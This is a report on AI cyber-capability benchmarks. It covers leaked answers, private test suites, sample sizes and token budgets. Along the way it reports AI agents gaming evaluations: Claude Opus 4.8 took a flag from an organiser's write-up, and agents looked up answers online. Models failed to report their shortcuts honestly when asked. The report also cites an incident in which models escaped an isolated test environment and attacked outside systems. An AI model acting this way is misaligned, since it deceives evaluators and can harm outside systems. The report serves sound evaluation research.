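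The method first turns the record of a run, called a trace, into a single chronological list of commands and outputs. An AI judge labels each step with an attack stage, such as gathering information or exploitation, and with a technique. The software then looks for the first appearance of the flag and the first step that exploited the target. It can find the flag directly in the trace, but the judge has to infer which step was the exploit because the method has no reference solutions.

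If the flag came from the target after an exploit, the run counts as a genuine solve. If it came from the target without an exploit, the run is labeled "undemonstrated exploit". A flag from an outside source counts as looked up. When the flag first appears in the agent's own reasoning, a person decides where it came from.

Milner and colleagues ran the analysis with two judge models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Security researchers also re-judged 92 runs without seeing the labels, and agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine solve" labels and 86.7% of the "undemonstrated exploit" labels. The labels are accurate enough to estimate broad proportions, but the label on any one run could be wrong.

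The agents recovered 1,056 flags. Some of the counts below follow from the published percentages and totals.

| How the agent got the flag | Flags | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrated exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in its reasoning, as confirmed by a person | 115 | 10.9% |
| Flag exposed in the environment | 151 | 14.3% |
| Recalled from memory | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up outside the environment | 8 | 0.8% |
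| Leaked in the run's context, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

The share of flags with a demonstrated exploit ranged across benchmarks from 62%, on Cybench, to 87%. Counting only those flags lowered every model's score by 17.4–22.6% and changed the models' ranking. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. On individual benchmarks, it ranged from −0.06 on the Hack The Box set to 0.88 on Cybench.

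With only six models, a few small score changes can alter their ranking. The size of the correction depended much more on the benchmark than on the model, so there is little sign that shortcuts raised some models' scores more than others'. The result is better evidence that small gaps between models on these benchmarks are unreliable.

### A missing exploit is not the same as contamination

Few of the other 27% of flags appear to be memorised answers. Of the 127 that first appeared in an agent's reasoning, people judged that agents had recalled only 9 and worked out 115. On one reverse-engineering task, all six models worked out the flag without running the intended attack. The stricter score gives them no credit, although they solved the problem.

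Exposed flags were a much bigger problem than recalled ones, and they need a different remedy. A model that has never seen a task can still take its flag from a readable file, so replacing the task with a new one built just as carelessly won't help. On easy tasks, reading a file may be roughly what the task's designer intended. Milner and colleagues admit that a person can't always tell an exploit from a shortcut in such cases.

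Broken tasks also lead models to take shortcuts. In one Cybench run, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target, so it found the organisers' public repository and took the flag from a write-up there. The six models recovered flags in a median of 36% of Cybench runs, which is surprisingly low for a benchmark that Mythos Preview had nearly saturated. Unreachable targets and the $3 limit per attempt may partly explain both the low rate and the high share of shortcuts.

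However, the nine recalled flags are only a minimum count of the cases where memory helped. A model may recall the method from a write-up without recalling the flag, and if it carries out that method against the target, CTF-ABACUS records a genuine solve. This shows that the agent can perform the attack, but not that it could have worked it out on an unfamiliar system. Comparing old tasks with fresh ones can detect this kind of help, which is a reason to take the CTFusion gap seriously even though few flags were recalled.

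### Evidence against large effects

Some benchmarks with hidden tasks show no sign of contamination. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested three agents on electrical engineering problems such as calculating fault currents. Each agent attempted 41 public cases and 41 new ones that a program had generated from a secret random seed. All three had higher average scores on the new cases than on the public ones (0.995 against 0.973, 1.000 against 0.973, and 0.973 against 0.951), whereas agents that had memorised public answers should have done worse on the new cases.

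This shows that public tests don't always inflate scores. But the scores were already near the maximum, there was only one new case of each type, and Trashchenkov thinks the new cases may have been slightly easier. The benchmark was also new, whereas write-ups for many CTF tasks have been online for years.

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) changed the program code of 16 hacking tasks from Cybench and InterCode-CTF but kept the same weakness in each. Renaming variables and functions made little difference to how many tasks models solved, and models still solved 94% after the researchers inserted unused functions. So the models weren't relying on recognising the exact text, though they could still have remembered the method, which worked on every version. The researchers also chose tasks that earlier models could already solve reliably, so the result may not extend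 to harder ones.

### Remedies and what they cost

Keeping tasks private prevents some leaks but not all. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, point out that a hidden task can be based on public material. For example, if a task tests a catalogued flaw, the flaw's description and patch may be in the training data even if the task is not. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, reports that AI coding agents recalled official patches in a security benchmark run by Endor Labs, a security company.

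In a live contest, a model cannot have memorised the answers or look up published ones, provided the organisers have not reused an old task. But evaluators cannot control the difficulty, and they have only a weekend or so to run the test. Lee and colleagues could not repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable margins of error. Their software also needs a particular competition platform, which was used for 45 of the 192 online events they counted between January and August 2025. Once write-ups appear, the tasks are as vulnerable to leaked answers as any others.

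Newly generated variants are cheaper and available at any time. But a model can still submit a flag it remembers unless the variant changes the flag, and reuse a method it remembers unless the variant changes the weakness. Heavy alterations can also make the task harder. When Honarvar and colleagues ran the code through a tool that encrypts its text and compresses it, the success rate fell to between 23% and 29%. This drop doesn't show that the models had memorised the originals, because the agents also had to undo the encryption and compression.

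Evaluators can instead use only tasks that date from after a model's training data ends. This controls well for memorized answers, but the set of usable tasks shrinks with every new model. It also doesn't prevent a model from looking up answers during the test, and a new task may still follow a very familiar pattern.

Benchmark authors can put a unique marker string in their files so that developers can find them and remove them from training data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists such strings and encryption among the standard protections. Markers take almost no effort to add, but they only work if developers filter for them, and a player's write-up on a personal website won't contain the marker.

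Blocking internet access stops ordinary look-ups but makes tests less realistic. Human hackers search the web constantly, and AISI has deliberately left access on in some tests because a capable attacker would have it. Evaluators could block only the sites that host write-ups, but they would have to find them all. A strong agent may also bypass the block. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models escaped from a cyber evaluation's isolated environment and attacked outside systems.

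Transcript review can catch look-ups and exposed flags after a test has run, but it takes a lot of work. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 transcripts from the institute's tests and notes that many run to dozens of pages. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* says that CAISI used AI reviewers to search its transcripts because reading every one by hand would have been infeasible.

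Simpler checks don't seem to work. Milner and colleagues ran a keyword search on the command that first produced the flag, but it raised an alarm for 28.2% of genuine solves and 29.0% of unsupported ones, so it couldn't distinguish them. When AISI asked models whether they had done anything suspicious, the models did not reliably report their shortcuts, and described them as wrong less than half the time.

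Whether an agent can look up the answers depends on the tools and access it has on a particular run, so benchmark developers can't guarantee in advance that no agent will find them. Angulo and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators should record the precautions taken alongside each score.

### What contamination does to a trend

Contamination makes a single score too high. Its effect on a trend depends on whether the inflation changes from one model to the next:

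measured improvement = real improvement + change in inflation

Suppose a model's true success rate is 20% and its successor's is 40%. If leaked answers add 2 points to the first score and 12 to the second, the benchmark score rises from 22% to 52%, an improvement of 30 points instead of 20. If they add 5 points to both, both scores are too high, but the measured improvement is still 20 points.

Scores on a fixed set of old tasks are likely to become more inflated over time, because later models train on later data, which includes more published solutions. Even Cybench's newest tasks are old enough that every recent model could have trained on solutions to them. Growing inflation would make progress look too fast and the benchmark saturate too early. But near the maximum score, the bias can reverse and make progress look too slow, because an older model's inflated score leaves less room for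 improvement.

Looking up answers online may add to the bias. CAISI warns that more capable models may become better at finding new ways to cheat, and in its logs GPT-5 found flags online more often than the older o3. AISI saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it attempted shortcuts. Both findings could hold if stronger models attempt shortcuts equally often but succeed more often. The four successful look-ups in CAISI's logs are too few to show whether this happens.

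Fixing these flaws partway through a series of tests makes progress appear to slow. If an evaluator blocks internet access or repairs an exposed flag after testing one model, the next model can't gain points from the shortcut that the older one could use. To compare the two, the evaluator would have to rerun the older model under the new conditions.

Replacing tasks with a harder set also makes it difficult to follow progress over time, as *Agent Island* (2026) notes. Live competitions offer a partial substitute for fixed tasks, because they compare models with human teams. GPT-4.1 with EnIGMA came 335th at UIUCTF, where 642 teams solved at least one task. Forecasters could track such placings from year to year, but the competitors change too, and human teams increasingly use AI.

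A better method is to run several older models on each new set of tasks, so that a change in difficulty affects all of them. This requires the older models to remain available. Lee and colleagues had to leave Claude 3.5 Sonnet out of their prior-knowledge experiment because Anthropic had retired it.

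## How private cyber test suites work

Keeping a test's tasks private is a natural response to leaked answers. The best-known private cyber suites belong to AISI, Irregular and the AI developers. Outsiders depend on what these owners release, which ranges from a technical report to a single percentage.

| Suite | Owner | What the agent faces | What outsiders get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow suite | AISI | 95 self-contained hacking tasks | Average scores, often by difficulty tier |
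| The Last Ones and Cooling Tower | AISI | Simulated networks with a planted attack route | A paper on the ranges, numbers of solves and, for some models, average steps |
| Zero Energy | AISI | A hardened simulated network with no planted route | A technical report with run times, costs and known faults |
| CyScenarioBench | Irregular | 10 multi-stage attack scenarios | Average success rates |
| FrontierCyber | Irregular | 226 challenges on real software and devices | The design, total solves and success rates by predicted difficulty |
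| Internal ranges | OpenAI | 15 simulated networks | A pass or fail for each range |
| OSS-Fuzz test | Anthropic | Open-source programs in which to find flaws | Results in a system card |

### AISI's narrow suite and ranges

AISI sorts its narrow tasks into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, but only six tasks would take eight hours or more. AISI reports that no model could complete an expert-tier task before April 2025. It reports that a year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-tier tasks 73% of the time.

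Even a simple average like this can be hard for outsiders to interpret. When AISI tested GPT-5.5 soon afterwards, Digital Watch gave the expert-tier scores as 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. That puts Mythos Preview slightly behind GPT-5.5, whereas its earlier score of 73% would put it slightly ahead. AISI may have changed the tasks or run the model again. Outsiders can't rerun the tasks to find out, so it is safest to treat the two models as about equal on this tier.

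AISI's first two ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network. Experts at AISI arranged the machines, services and flaws into a chain, so a route to the goal certainly exists. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes "The Last Ones", in which the agent must steal data from a protected internal database. The agent has to find its way around the network, steal credentials, move between machines and do some reverse engineering. The task has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones.

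Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes "Cooling Tower" as a simulated 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

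AISI built Zero Energy without a planted route to the goal, working for five months with help from the US security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the security design, and Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, citing another outlet's summary, reports that the reviewers found no complete route. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every attempt.

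Leaving out the planted route makes the test more realistic but makes failure ambiguous. If every model had failed Zero Energy, AISI couldn't have known whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in. The Astra models' success showed that there was a way in, but because of the router fault, it doesn't show that the network AISI meant to build can be broken.

AISI also chooses which models to write about. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report covers research on more than 30 systems over two years, but its list of posts up to the end of 2025 has stand-alone accounts of pre-release capability tests for only two named models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. Outsiders can't check whether the models AISI left out would change the trends it reports, though trends drawn from many models can still be sound.

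### Irregular's scenarios

Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* argues that tests of isolated skills are useful but can't represent a real attack, which requires chaining many tasks together. Irregular responded with a suite of scenarios based on research into real attacks, which no model it had tested could solve at the time. CyScenarioBench appears to be that suite or its successor. An agent must plan an attack, carry it out from beginning to end and recover when something goes wrong. The agent's score is the share of runs in which it completes the whole attack.

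Epoch AI collected the developers' own figures for five of the models below. Irregular published those for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Developer | CyScenarioBench score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 27% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |
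| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 59% |

In June 2026, Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores from different developers were comparable. Irregular published the two later OpenAI results after that, so the confirmation doesn't strictly cover them. Gemini 3 Pro and Muse Spark both scored 0% but may still have differed in capability, since one might have failed at the last step of every scenario and the other at the first.

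GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of the 10 scenarios at least once, and its average success rate was 59%. If Irregular weighted the scenarios equally, the model succeeded in about two-thirds of its runs on those nine. For an attacker who can fail a few times and try again, the number of scenarios completed at least once matters more than the average.

Irregular also has a set of 22 shorter tasks, the Atomic Challenges, divided into three groups. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both network attack and finding and exploiting flaws, where GPT-5.6 Sol had already scored 94% and 85%. On evasion, Astra scored 52% and Sol scored 51%.

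### FrontierCyber, step by step

A planted flaw may be much easier to find than a real one. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes tests by Booz Allen, a US consulting firm, in which every model scored near the maximum against a planted flaw. All nine frontier models scored zero against a real, unseen flaw in a large software library. One library is a tiny sample, but the contrast suggests why Irregular wanted a benchmark made from real systems.

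Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes how Irregular built a private test suite. Each challenge begins with a real system, such as a phone, a router, a database or a service that processes image files. Irregular sets a goal and a starting position, including the agent's tools, access, information and budget, but doesn't plant a flaw or suggest where to look. In one challenge, the agent controls an ordinary app on a physical phone and must steal a file from the Downloads folder. In another, the agent can only send the phone a text message. Every model starts from the same position but can choose its own route. A hidden flag becomes readable only if the agent reaches the goal.

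Irregular then estimates how hard each challenge is without knowing its solution. It considers the programming language, how much of the code the agent can see, how thoroughly other people have searched the code for flaws, how often they have found them, how many steps an attack would probably need, and how strong the defences are. For a phone or router, it starts from the closest software it can score, such as a browser if the attack begins with a web link, and adjusts for the device and the goal. It uses the estimate to rate each challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite.

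During the run, tripwires record partial progress. For example, a phone's web browser has no legitimate access to the list of other installed apps, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the agent's reasoning, the agent has probably obtained information from outside the browser. This points to a real flaw even if the agent never reaches the goal. Other tripwires include distinctive files and database entries.

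A program checks whether the agent got the flag. Experts judge partial solutions, with help from an AI grader that Irregular calibrates against expert marks. Irregular compares its difficulty predictions with the models' results across the whole suite, since a single prediction could easily be wrong.

Finally, Irregular ties each score to a snapshot, which records the challenges, software versions, starting positions and scoring rules on a given date. A challenge can become easier even if nobody changes it. For example, if someone publishes a flaw in the database that the agent is attacking, a test of finding flaws becomes a test of using a known one. Irregular therefore considers scores comparable only if the models faced the same snapshot at the same time, which rules out comparing a June run with a September run on the same snapshot.

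In the most recent published comparison, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

These figures are good evidence of improvement, but they cast doubt on the difficulty bands. If the predictions of difficulty were accurate, success rates should fall from Easy to Hard. But GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well in all three bands, and both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Perhaps the bands contain different kinds of target, and the models are good at the kinds Irregular expected to be hard. Whatever the reason, the rise from 34 to 86 is more trustworthy than any claim about the level of difficulty a model has reached.

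Some of the 86 solves may have relied on known flaws, because FrontierCyber includes some older software versions with such flaws and Irregular's published totals don't separate these challenges from those that required a new discovery. In one of Irregular's case studies, GPT-6 Astra ran its own code through a flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine, but the browser's content sandbox was switched off. In an ordinary browser, an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Irregular used the same snapshot for both models but didn't give the dates of the runs, so readers can't confirm that it followed its own timing rule.

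### Developers' own tests

OpenAI has 15 internal ranges. Each gives the agent an abstract goal, and the agent must make a plan and chain together the kinds of weaknesses that real networks have. OpenAI counts a range as passed if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in one attempt in ten would pass about 81% of the time, so a pass shows that the model can complete the attack, but not that it can do so reliably.

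OpenAI was concerned that public benchmarks might be contaminated, so it built another test for GPT-6 Astra from severe, recently disclosed flaws. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the model found and used two previously unknown flaws during this test. OpenAI also had experts lead assessments of the model. In one, according to Gooding, an exploit that gained higher privileges on a hardened operating system took less than 12 hours to develop. Such an assessment is strong evidence of what the model can do with expert direction, but it is hard to repeat in the same way for the next model.

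Anthropic has a private test based on OSS-Fuzz, the Google service whose records supplied the flaws used in CyberGym. The test covers both finding flaws in programs and exploiting them. In June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, and thought this test, which only Anthropic could run, might be the closest thing to one.

In an earlier example from 2025, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 private challenges, and the model solved 11.

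A company that publishes only a chart can also choose a flattering scale. XBOW, a security company with access to Mythos Preview, reports results on its private web-hacking test as odds, meaning successes divided by failures. Raising the success rate from 80% to 90% more than doubles the odds, from 4 to 9, so small gains look large when the success rate is already high. Epoch AI converted the odds back into success rates but couldn't confirm any further details with XBOW.

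### What ten attempts can show

On The Last Ones, 6 solves in 10 looks twice as good as 3 in 10. But suppose that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally capable, and the nine successes fell among the 20 runs by chance. Fisher's exact test calculates how often they would then split at least as unevenly as 6 and 3. There are 184,756 ways to choose which 10 of the 20 runs belong to Mythos Preview, and 68,332 of them give a split at least that uneven in one direction or the other:

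p = 68,332 ÷ 184,756 ≈ 0.37

A gap this large would therefore appear in more than a third of such comparisons between equal models, so 20 runs are too few to tell whether the two models differ. AISI would need roughly 40 to 50 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 60% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level.

A score of zero is also less informative than it looks. If a model's true success rate is r, the chance that it fails ten independent attempts in a row is (1 − r)^10. This falls to 5% when r is about 26%:

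(1 − 0.26)^10 ≈ 0.05

A model that solves a task in 0 of 10 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 26% (one-sided 95% bound). Mythos Preview's 3 solves on Cooling Tower showed for the first time that a model could complete it. But compared with another model's 0 of 10, they are weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better at it (p = 0.21).

Large differences can be statistically significant even in small samples. By the same kind of bound, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 solves in 12 runs of Zero Energy imply a true success rate of at least 78% under the test conditions. Even if AISI had given GPT-5.6 Sol only three attempts, the difference between the two models would have a p-value of about 0.002.

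Counting completed steps gives more information per run than counting only full solves. When AISI first compared the two models on The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, GPT-5.5 solved it in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3. The Decoder reports that both averaged around 22 steps, which supports the view that they were close. But ten runs of 32 steps give far less information than 320 separate tasks, because an agent that gets stuck at step 17 may never get to try the remaining 15.

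Ten runs is a normal sample for a cyber range. When AISI compared an existing range with a new one, it tested seven models in 122 runs, an average of fewer than nine per model on each range. Time may be a tighter limit on sample size than cost. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, and AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra over only four days. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 40 runs would come to about $17,000, so cost doesn't fully explain the small samples.

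More runs also wouldn't make up for having few tasks. A hundred attempts at The Last Ones would give a precise success rate for that network, but the model might do much better or worse on a different one. FrontierCyber has far more challenges, but only seven are in the Elite band. A model that could solve a third of all challenges at that level would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

### Faults, missing defenders and interested parties

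Outsiders can find mistakes in a public benchmark, as Epoch AI did in CyberGym, but in a private suite the owner has to find them. AISI's own review missed the router fault that made the Zero Energy range easier than intended. CyberScoop also reports that AISI once gave a model a misconfigured cyber task that was impossible to solve. If nobody notices such a task, it lowers the highest attainable score. Outsiders therefore can't assume that hidden faults make private scores too high or that they make them too low.

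To its credit, AISI found and disclosed both problems. It also checks for shortcuts, which agents can take on private tasks too. Among the models The Decoder gives figures for, the share of AISI's cyber runs with an attempted shortcut ranged from 7.8% for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

Most of the targets also have no defenders, and The Last Ones did not penalize an agent for actions that would set off alarms on a real network. This could matter a lot, because the ability to avoid detection may not improve along with other hacking skills. GPT-6 Astra far outscored GPT-5.6 Sol on Irregular's complete attack scenarios, but the two were level on its evasion tasks. Academic researchers have begun to add defenders. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) pits an AI attacker against an AI defender, both running Claude Opus 4.6.

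Commercial relationships are another reason for caution. OpenAI and Anthropic use Irregular's tests to assess their models, and Irregular describes them as partners. Its published accounts don't mention payment, but a testing company that relies on developers for work or early access has a reason to keep them happy. The direction of any bias is unclear, because a developer might want a high score to impress customers or a low one to avoid restrictions. Irregular did conclude that offensive use of GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, which doesn't suggest that it hides unwelcome findings. Still, readers can't see results that a developer and a testing company agree not to publish.

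Testing can also expose private tasks to a model's developer. The strongest models usually run on their developers' computers, so the task's instructions and the agent's commands pass through those computers. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have all reported scores on CyScenarioBench, a suite the public can't see. A developer can promise to delete the records and keep them out of training data, but outsiders have little way to check.

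### Privacy does not prevent saturation

A test suite can become too easy even if its answers stay hidden. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's narrow suite on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth as well once AISI lifted the token limit. The suite could show that these models handled tasks of up to 12 hours, but not at what length they would become less reliable.

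Scores on CyScenarioBench rose from 0% for Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, to 59% for GPT-6 Astra ten months later. GPT-6 Astra has solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, but its average score is low enough that the benchmark can still be used to rank models by reliability.

Zero Energy saturated even faster. AISI said it "was solved the first time we used it", in a post quoted by The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The range still separates GPT-5.6 Sol from the two Astra models, but the Astra models' results differ only in time and cost. AISI plans a new version with better network isolation and two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside. To compare results, it will need to rerun the Astra models on that version.

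FrontierCyber seems to have the most room left for higher scores, with 140 of its 226 challenges unsolved by GPT-6 Astra. But nobody knows how many of those 140 can be solved. A fully updated phone may contain no flaw that leads from a text message to the owner's contacts, in which case every model will fail that challenge. ExploitGym has the same problem, but its builders could estimate what share of its flaws are exploitable.

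## Attempts, token budgets and model versions

A score depends on how testers run a model as well as on the model itself. When every model fails a task, the task may be impossible, or the testers may have stopped each attempt too early. Public and private tests often differ in number of attempts, budget, tools and even model version, so two equally capable models can have very different published scores.

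### Counting attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a task in one attempt out of ten (p = 0.10) scores 10% at pass@1, 72% at pass@12 and 81% at pass@16, even though its ability doesn't change.

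This formula works for a single task, but benchmarks report an average over many tasks, which isn't enough to work out pass@k. The hypothetical benchmarks below all have an average success rate of 10%.

| Success rates on individual tasks | pass@1 | pass@12 | pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% on every task | 10% | 72% | 81% |
| 20% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 10% | 47% | 49% |
| 100% on a tenth of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

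Extra attempts only help on tasks that the model solves some of the time. Putting the average success rate into the formula therefore gives the highest possible pass@k, and the true figure can be much lower. SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, seems to be an example. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that relays OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have solved 96% within four attempts.

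Epoch AI lists the measure behind each of the scores it collected.

| Test | Whose results | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Professional-level CTFs | OpenAI | pass@12, from 16 attempts |
| Internal ranges | OpenAI | pass@16 |
| CVE-Bench | OpenAI | pass@1 |
| SCONE-Bench (405 smart contracts that attackers have exploited) | Anthropic | pass@8 |
| Narrow suite and ranges | AISI | pass@1 |
| CyScenarioBench | Several developers | pass@1 |
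| Cybench, CyberGym, ExploitGym | Leaderboards and papers | pass@1 |

OpenAI alone uses three values of k. Its pass@12 figure is ambiguous because OpenAI says it is measured "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt). The usual method averages over every way of choosing 12 of the 16 attempts, so a task that the model solved once counts as 75%. If OpenAI instead picks the 12 most successful attempts, a single solve counts as 100% and the measure is equivalent to pass@16.

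Pass@k is a suitable measure when an attacker can keep trying, but on a monitored network a failed attempt may alert the defenders, so pass@1 is more relevant there.

A high k also means a bigger total budget, since 16 full attempts can use 16 times as many tokens as one. To separate the two effects, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long. On TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, the ten short runs scored 72.0% on average and the single long run 65.7%. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower when it was split. The researchers didn't try this on hacking tasks, which also involve long sessions of commands.

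### How much budget is enough?

Until late 2025, evaluators had some reason to keep token budgets small. Models tended to lose track of their earlier work or get stuck after a failure, so extra tokens mostly added cost. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and Irregular, suggests that this had changed.

AISI and Irregular each ran models released before and during November 2025 on a subset of their private tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps of the agent's loop). A model can only read a limited amount of text at once, so AISI used compaction, which condenses the history of a long attempt to fit. Irregular did something similar.

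Recent models productively used 10 to 50 times more tokens than typical evaluations allowed. Older models also improved with larger budgets, but by less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5 points per doubling, so the next 5 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt.

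Individual attempts were still cheap. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest challenges cost close to $100 per run. But at $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

The joint study had enough samples to show that budgets matter, but too few to give precise success rates. AISI and Irregular also couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's. Still, the main result has held up on a wider set of models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* covers ten models on 71 AISI tasks, and all ten were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so even those scores are minimums.

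### Low caps and high caps

A low cap, such as the 2.5 million tokens in AISI's long-running trend, keeps models comparable at a reasonable cost and delays saturation, but it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that the tokens an agent needs grow with the time a skilled human would take, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1. A task ten times as long would therefore need five to ten times as many tokens. No model that AISI tested finished the range "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a score of zero at 10 million is weak evidence of whether a model could complete it.

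AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens, so a low token cap becomes more misleading as models improve. A cap that barely affects an old model may hide much of what a newer one can do.

A high token cap gives a result closer to the model's full ability, but evaluators may not have comparable results for older models. For its April 2026 report, AISI ran Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones" with up to 100 million tokens but gave GPT-4o 10 million. For three other models, the averages cover 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only 5 runs beyond that, so a bend in one of those models' lines at 10 million tokens could come partly from the change in sample.

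Token budgets can also differ within one suite. Mythos Preview's 73% on expert-level tasks comes from attempts of up to 50 million tokens, so it isn't directly comparable with scores from the 2.5-million-token trend.

### The cost of a success

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If an attempt under a low token cap costs $2 on average and succeeds 5% of the time, each success costs $40. If a higher cap raises the average cost to $8 and the success rate to 30%, each success costs about $27. If doubling the average cost to $16 raises the success rate only to 35%, each success costs about $46. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success falls and then rises in this way on difficult tasks. Spending is most efficient at the cap with the lowest cost per success, but the model may be able to solve more tasks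 with a higher cap.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared the costs of AI agents on attack and defence tasks. It used 39 Cybench tasks for attack and 31 questions for defence from BOTS v1, a public exercise in which an analyst searches security logs to investigate a defaced website and a ransomware infection. Each agent attempted every task three times, usually with a limit of $2.10 per attempt.

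On Cybench, GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the tasks at a reported $1.16 per solve, DeepSeek v4 Flash 86.4% at $1.45, and Claude Opus 4.8 76.2% at $3.18. The dollar figures appear to be the cost of all three attempts divided by the average number of tasks solved in one attempt, so each solve probably cost about a third of the reported amount, which would not change the ranking.

Kassianik and colleagues then rescored the completed runs, counting any attempt that cost more than $0.80 as a failure. Under this lower limit, Opus 4.8 lost 18.8 points, DeepSeek v4 Flash 10.3 and GPT-5.5 2.6. DeepSeek's extra solves above $0.80 cost about four and a half times the average for those within the limit.

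A larger budget helped DeepSeek v4 Flash much less as a defender. Doubling its spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 moved its BOTS score from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. Opus 4.8 got the best defensive score, 93.9%, with 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek made more than 4,000. Kassianik and colleagues conclude that choosing the right search matters more in this kind of work than making many searches.

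That conclusion may be right, but BOTS v1 is weak evidence for it. Given only the questions and no logs, Opus 4.8 earned 50.0% of the points and GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%. A larger budget adds little on questions a model can already answer without the logs. DeepSeek also hit a separate 250-message limit in 14 of its 93 attempts at the higher cap, which may have stopped it from spending the extra money.

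The same token budget can cost more with one model than another because developers charge different prices. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* covers tests by the security company XBOW, which found Mythos Preview unusually precise for the number of tokens it used. But XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money.

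### Two models called Mythos Preview

AISI's two sets of cyber range results for Mythos Preview came from different checkpoints. The later checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" twice as often as the earlier one and was the only one of the two to complete "Cooling Tower". The Decoder reports that Anthropic gave the later checkpoint to its partners, so AISI's first report seems to have understated the capability of the model those partners had.

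The shared name confused the public debate over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found that the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability, and that some people who saw no difference were relying on results from that checkpoint. The later checkpoint was much better at writing exploits.

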